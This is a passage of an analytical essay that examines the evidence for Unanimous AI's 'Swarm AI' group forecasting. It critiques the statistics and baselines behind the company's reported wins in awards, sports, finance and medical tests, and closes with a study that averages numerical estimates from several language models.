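The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three people guess 60, 80 and 130 when the truth is 100. Their average squared error is about 967 and the variance is about 867, so the squared error of their mean, 90, is 100.

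However, a smaller spread doesn't necessarily make the group less accurate. If all three people talk and settle on 90, the spread falls to zero and most of their individual error disappears, while the group's error stays at 100. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, use the same reasoning to show that people can benefit from social influence even when the group's average does not improve.

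In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates. Those who saw the average or the estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their groups did not become significantly more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about Brainpower, which rises when people agree quickly, whether or not they are right.

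Rosenberg and Willcox reply that herding comes from sequential input, as on a site like Reddit, where early votes influence later ones. They cite an experiment in which a single early upvote shifted the final result by more than 25%. In a swarm, everybody pulls at once, which protects people's first pulls from influence but not their later ones. The Zurich students also answered simultaneously within each round, and they still converged.

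Simultaneous input does seem to reduce one risk. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, built a model of either/or questions and compared it with four earlier experiments. When people answer in turn, a wrong first answer can lead the rest astray. When they answer together, more of them have to be wrong at the start for that to happen. In the simultaneous version, each person's chance of choosing correctly is

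$$P = (1-w)\,I + w\,\frac{x^2}{x^2+(1-x)^2}$$

where $I$ is the chance of being right alone, $x$ is the share of the group that is currently right and $w$ is the weight people give to others. Suppose $w$ is 0.5. If 60% would be right alone, a large group that keeps updating settles at 75% correct. If only 40% would be right alone, it settles at 25%. Moderate influence therefore helps on questions that most people get right and hurts on those that most get wrong.

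Becker and colleagues explain this by noting that people in the majority rarely change their minds, so the majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. A group's vote can even get worse while its numerical estimate improves. In their example, a company can buy software for $100,000 or build it for less, but its staff don't know the true cost of building. Before discussion, their average estimate is $132,500 and 60% vote against building. Afterwards, the average improves to $120,000, but 80% vote against building.

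This objection applies to swarms, which usually choose from a list. Rosenberg and Willcox describe a question from a social sensitivity test that most people got wrong on their own but 62% of small swarms got right. But they chose that question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often swarms overcome a mistaken majority.

Other research shows that interaction can improve numerical estimates. Becker describes an experiment first published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. People in networks of 40 saw the average estimate of their contacts and revised their own twice. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the error of the group's median fell by 12% and that of its mean by 10%, even though the estimates became much less diverse. The people who were furthest off revised the most, which moved the average toward the truth. In networks with one highly connected member,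 the outcome depended on whether that person's estimate drew the others toward the truth or away from it.

A swarm resembles the equal networks because everyone sees the same puck, but it becomes more like the unequal ones if a few confident people or the software's weights dominate the result. Equality may not be enough either, since *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets and found that the effect of a network's structure also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed.

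*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a live audience of 5,180. People first answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower alone, then had a minute to agree on an answer in groups of five. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual answers. The group answers also beat a confidence-weighted average of their members' estimates, so the benefit of discussion went beyond giving confident members more weight.

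But a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates. The benefit came from combining the answers of several groups that had talked separately, which suggests running a few small swarms and averaging their answers instead of relying on one. In a follow-up experiment, participants said that sharing arguments contributed most to their agreement. People in a swarm can't share arguments through the puck, so these results offer only limited support for swarming.

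### What markets and better polls offer

Rosenberg and Willcox also criticise prediction markets because each trade involves only one buyer and one seller, trades happen in sequence, and markets suffer from bubbles and momentum. But every trader can see the price and respond to it, so a market is also a closed loop, though usually a much slower one than a swarm.

Markets give participants a personal stake in being right, which swarms usually lack. Traders lose money when they are wrong and have a reason to bet more when they have good information, whereas swarm participants lose nothing by pulling hard on the puck. Markets can also stay open for months, with prices changing as news arrives, while a swarm has to meet again to revise its answer. However, swarms can answer questions that no later event will settle, such as what a group's priorities should be.

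Dana, Atanasov, Tetlock and Mellers (2019) asked people to state a probability each time they traded on a geopolitical event. When the researchers combined these estimates using methods that had worked well before, the results were at least as accurate as the market's prices. This weakens the claim that behaviour reveals more than self-report, so a swarm that outperforms a market may still be less accurate than a good poll.

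The choice of average matters too. When Lorenz and colleagues asked for Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre, the mean of the first answers was 2,644 and the median was 130. A few huge guesses had inflated the mean. A fair test of swarming would therefore use the same people for the swarm and the poll, ask them how confident they are, and fix the way of combining their answers in advance. It would also give the poll a second round, so that any remaining advantage could be credited to the live interaction.

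## What the accuracy experiments found

Most accuracy tests of Swarm AI come from Unanimous AI and its collaborators. In nearly all of them, people answer a set of questions alone in a survey, then answer the same questions together as a swarm. The swarm usually gets more answers right than its average member, and often more than a simple vote. But the votes usually ignore how sure people are, and people consider each question a second time only when they answer as a swarm.

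### The 2015 Oscars

Before the 2015 Academy Awards, Unanimous AI surveyed 48 people about the top 15 categories, then had seven of them answer again as a swarm. The swarm got 11 right. The company's June 2015 press release compares this with an average of 6 for the individuals. But its blog post from the same year, *Of Mold and Men (and social swarms…)*, and Rosenberg's July essay give 6 as the score of the group's most popular picks.

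Unanimous AI reported in a 2016 post that the most popular picks got 7 right, the best individual got 9, and the average person got "3 of 15 correct (40%)". Since 40% of 15 is 6, the 3 looks like a slip, and the individual average was probably 6, as stated in the press release.

With so few questions, a single award can decide whether the result meets the usual 5% standard. In the best case for the swarm, it got everything right that the popular picks did, plus four more awards. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that all four would favor the swarm is 1 in 16, which misses the standard. If the popular picks got 6 right instead of the likelier 7, there would be five such awards and the chance would be 1 in 32, which meets it. The company also compared a poll of 48 people with a swarm of seven, without reporting how a vote among the seven would have done.

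The comparison with experts is closer than the 2016 post suggests. In that post, the company claims to have beaten the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had predicted only six categories. Unanimous AI's *How a Collaborative A.I. beat the Experts* reports that the swarm and FiveThirtyEight each got five of those six right.

### Bets on American football

At the end of the 2015 college football season, the company asked 75 fans from Reddit to predict nine bowl games against the point spread, a bookmaker's handicap meant to make each bet close to even. According to Unanimous AI's *75 Fans crush ESPN's predictions by using Swarm A.I*, the fans averaged 4.64 correct picks individually and got 6 as a swarm. The post lists the ESPN experts' score as 5 in one place and 4 in another. The swarm also picked the eventual champion, which brought its return on ten $10 bets to 34%.

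Someone tossing a coin would get at least six of nine such bets right about 25% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of skill. The company did not report a vote of the same 75 fans.

The next test used wagers on Super Bowl 50 in early 2016, on things such as yardage and turnovers. Rosenberg reports that a swarm of 29 fans got 68% right and made a 36% profit, while the most popular answers in a survey of 467 fans got 47% right and lost 9%. He says there were 20 wagers, but the percentages fit the scores of 13 and 9 out of 19 listed in *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam (Magoulas, 2023). By those scores, the swarm got four more wagers right. The survey doesn't show what the 29 fans would have chosen by voting, so the gap could partly reflect who was in each group.

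### Longer runs against models and bookmakers

Rosenberg and Pescetelli (2017), in *Amplifying Prediction Accuracy using Swarm A.I*, tested predictions for 50 English Premier League matches over five weeks. Each week, 25 to 31 fans, nearly all American, predicted ten matches alone and then as a swarm. Individuals got 55% right on average, and the swarm got 72%. A computer model from the University of Salford, whose forecasts the BBC published, got 64%, which is four fewer correct predictions than the swarm.

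Rosenberg and Pescetelli call the improvement over individuals a "131% amplification", but a rise from 55% to 72% is an increase of 31%. They also report it as significant at p = 0.03, but their test statistic, z = −1.78, gives about 0.075 on the usual two-sided test. They had everyone's survey answers but did not report how a vote would have scored.

Betting markets are a harder test. Best Practice AI reports that swarms of 25 to 35 fans picked the winner in 61% of 200 National Hockey League games in the 2017–18 season, compared with 55% for Las Vegas oddsmakers. According to Magoulas, betting on the swarm's forecasts would have turned $100 into $270 over 20 weeks. That return depends on the choice of games and the size of the bets, so the accuracy figures are more informative.

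The difference was 12 games, and its significance depends on how often the two disagreed. If they disagreed on 20 games, the swarm won those 16 to 4, which would be strong evidence. If they disagreed on 100, it won 56 to 44, which could easily be luck. Fans may also have seen the odds before they joined, so the swarm could have started from the market's forecast and adjusted it.

None of these sports tests compares the swarm with a weighted poll of the same people. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, a study of 256 football games that did not involve swarms, uses a stronger set of baselines, including a simple vote, a confidence-weighted vote, media experts and a statistical rating of the teams. In the "surprisingly popular" method, people also answer separately. They give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the method picks the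 answer that is more popular than they predicted.

### Traders, smiles and sweaters

*"Human Swarming" Amplifies Accuracy and ROI when Forecasting Financial Markets* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) compared swarms with both individual forecasts and a vote. Every Tuesday for 19 weeks, between 7 and 36 active traders predicted whether the S&P 500, gold, gold-mining shares and crude oil would be higher or lower by Friday. Individuals were right 56.6% of the time, the most popular predictions 66.2% and the swarms 77.0%.

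Voting alone produced almost half of the swarm's gain over individuals. This is a reason to discount the Premier League result, because any method of combining people's answers would probably have produced some of the 17-point gain.

The swarm got about eight more of the 76 forecasts right than the vote did (p = 0.022). But gold and gold-mining shares tend to move together, so the forecasts are not all independent, and the real uncertainty is larger. When each market was analyzed separately, the swarm's advantage was significant only for the S&P 500. A simulated investment returned 13.3% with the swarm's forecasts and 8.9% with the vote's, a difference that was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.077).

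The traders also said whether each price would move "by a little" or "by a lot", which the researchers included to gauge the traders' confidence. The researchers could have weighted the votes by these answers, but they report only the unweighted result.

In Rosenberg's smile test, five groups of 30 to 35 people watched 20 short clips and judged whether each smile was genuine. Individuals averaged 6.6 errors, votes 5.3 and swarms 3.6. He calls the improvement over individuals statistically significant at p = 0.111, which is more than twice the usual cut-off of 0.05. Everyone judged each clip twice, once alone and once in the swarm. He does not say which came first, so the swarms may have benefited from a second viewing.

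In *Sales Forecasting, Polls vs Swarms*, Willcox, Rosenberg and Schumann asked 13 young women to rank eight sweaters by expected sales. The swarm's top four accounted for 70% of actual sales, compared with 57% for the survey's top four. But the survey consisted of a single ranking, while the swarm first rated each sweater's trendiness and breadth of appeal, then eliminated the sweaters one by one. That longer procedure might have improved the ranking even without swarming.

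### Radiologists reading scans

The best-known medical test took place at Stanford's medical school in 2018. According to Magoulas, eight radiologists estimated the probability of pneumonia from 50 chest X-rays, first alone and then as a swarm. Schumann and colleagues reported that the swarm reduced diagnostic errors by more than 30%. The swarm also did better than deep-learning software built to diagnose pneumonia. Unanimous AI also lists a 2019 *npj Digital Medicine* paper on medical diagnosis whose title refers to partnership between humans and AI.

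Given the wisdom of crowds alone, one would expect a group to do better than individual radiologists. Willcox and colleagues write that the Stanford swarms also beat votes, but they give no figures. A vote is a poor baseline here because it turns each probability into a yes or no. Neither summary mentions the natural comparison, which is the mean or median of the eight probabilities. The swarm's estimate may have been a weighted average. The radiologists also saw every X-ray a second time and might have noticed something they had missed.

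A 2021 study by Shah and colleagues had two groups of radiologists grade meniscus damage on knee MRI scans. The swarms' grades agreed more closely with clinical and radiological reference standards than individual grades, majority votes or an AI system's grades did. Including majority votes makes this a better comparison than one with individuals alone, but it doesn't include weighted votes or account for the effect of reading the scans a second time.

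### Reading emotions from eyes

In the largest team experiment, Askay and colleagues tested 302 students at California Polytechnic State University, who belonged to 61 project teams of three to six people. Each student took "Reading the Mind in the Eyes", a test that involves choosing one of four emotions for each photograph of a person's eyes. One to three weeks later, each team took it again as a swarm. The researchers dropped one mislabelled question, which left 35.

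The result depends heavily on how one treats ties, which are common when so few people vote:

| Method | Error rate if ties count as wrong | Error rate with ties resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Team vote | 25.9% | 19.3% |
| Swarm | 15.3% | 15.3% |

In the last column, a vote tied between two answers earns half a point if one is correct, and a deadlocked swarm gets another 60 seconds. Votes tied on 12% of questions, while swarms deadlocked on only 0.6%. Resolving the ties this way shrinks the swarm's lead from 10.7 percentage points to 4.0, which is still significant (p < 0.002). The rest of the original lead came from swarms reaching a decision more often, which is useful to a team but doesn't show that they knew more about the answers.

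Some team votes were also missing a member who could still take part in the swarm, because only 266 of the 302 students completed the survey. In a team of four, one missing vote can easily change the result.

Askay and colleagues acknowledge that people may have remembered the photographs, though nobody had told them the correct answers. To rule this out, they would have needed another group that took the test alone both times. They also did not ask for confidence ratings, so they could not weight votes by confidence.

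*Amplifying the Collective Intelligence of Teams with Swarm AI*, the second account of this research, by Askay, Metcalf and colleagues, compares the swarms with a harder benchmark, the best individual in each team. The swarms averaged 29.5 correct answers, against 28.1 for those individuals. A team could not normally choose its best scorer to answer for everyone, because nobody knows in advance who that will be. The result suggests that the swarms did more than follow their strongest member, unless practice accounts for the difference of 1.4 questions.

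The vote scores in this account look less reliable. One team's vote got only 13 right, although the members of every team averaged at least 18.7. A gap that large probably means the vote lost points to ties or missing answers.

### A test from outside the company

Magoulas also ran his own experiment after the company's staff had trained him. He used the newer "slider" version of its platform, in which people move markers along a scale instead of pulling a puck. He asked 48 friends, relatives and acquaintances ten general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as how much of the world's population is left-handed. Participants had 25 seconds to answer alone, then another 25 to revise their answers while watching everyone else's.

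The group's average moved closer to the truth on five of the ten questions, moved further away on four, and stayed the same on one. Three of the improvements were statistically significant, and none of the declines were. Across all ten, the average error of the group's estimate fell from 9.9 to 9.0 percentage points. Nearly 80% of that small gain came from one question, about the share of the world's population once under British rule, where the error fell from 16.8 points to 9.3.

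Individuals benefited more than the group did. Their average error fell on nine of the ten questions, and overall it dropped from 15.7 to 12.7 points. This fits the earlier research in which social influence helps people even when the group's average barely changes.

One of the declines may come from a platform rule that participants had to move their marker at least 2 points in each round for their answer to count. For the share of the planet covered by water (71%), the group's first average was almost exactly right. It then drifted more than 2 points away, and 18 of the 48 people had moved by exactly 2 points. For the share of people who had caught COVID-19, however, the first average was 17 points too high, and interaction raised it by another 2.

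A second guess can help without any interaction. Magoulas borrowed the format of his questions from Vul and Pashler (2008), who found that the average of one person's successive guesses tends to be more accurate than a single guess. His participants all saw one another's answers in the second round, so his experiment cannot separate the effect of guessing again from the effect of seeing other people's answers.

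### The Kentucky Derby and other public predictions

Unanimous AI's most famous success came in May 2016, when a swarm predicted the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby in the right order. VentureBeat puts the odds at 542 to 1. Twenty horses can fill the first four places in 116,280 ways, so those odds imply that other bettors thought this order well over a hundred times more likely than a random one.

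A year later the racetrack, Churchill Downs, worked with the company on an official prediction by a swarm of professional handicappers and racing analysts. Slashdot's *Swarm AI Spectacularly Fails To Predict Kentucky Derby Winners A Second Time* (2017) reported that the swarm's first four picks finished fourth, eighth, tenth and first, so none was in the predicted position. Before the race, TechRepublic had noted that the 2017 field was more open than the previous year's, which had a few outstanding horses.

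Other failures are harder to find because they attract less publicity. A press headline about the US college basketball tournament, "Not even Unanimous A.I. could predict March Madness", is linked below Unanimous AI's 2016 Oscars post. The company announces its successes quickly. Its *How 68 Redditors beat ESPN, Sports Illustrated & the Bleacher Report* describes a swarm as "blowing away the experts" after a single correct prediction.

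A list of successful forecasts cannot measure accuracy without the number of attempts. Someone with no special insight who makes 100 separate bets, each with a 1 in 543 chance of winning, has about a 17% chance of winning at least one. Rosenberg told VentureBeat in 2019 that the system had learned from "hundreds of thousands of questions". Many of these were probably not forecasts, but even if only a small fraction were, some spectacular successes could have come from luck. A fair record would include every forecast, published before the event and scored in the same way.

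### Averaging answers from language models

*Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, a June 2026 conference paper by Brenne and Meske of Ruhr University Bochum, applies the name "artificial swarm intelligence" to language models. Brenne and Meske asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for numerical estimates on eight problems, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway or a company's average share price in 2024. For each problem they collected 30 answers from every model, plus a mixed set with ten from each, using 960 prompts in total.

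The experiment had no real-time loop. The researchers ran each prompt separately, showed no model another's answer, and averaged the results, so the experiment tested the wisdom of crowds with language models.

Averaging reduced the error in all but one of the 32 comparisons. The largest reduction was on the subway question, where the mixed set's individual answers were off by 110% on average and their mean was off by 72%. But some reduction is almost guaranteed because, as with people, errors in opposite directions cancel out. The exception was Claude's prediction of the 2024 share price of an unnamed online retailer (Amazon), where its estimates all missed in the same direction.

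The mixed average was more accurate than either model's own average on three of the eight problems. Gemini's average was the most accurate on three, and Claude's on two. Mixing models protected against the worst errors, such as Gemini's 403% error on the subway question, but a single model's average was often more accurate.
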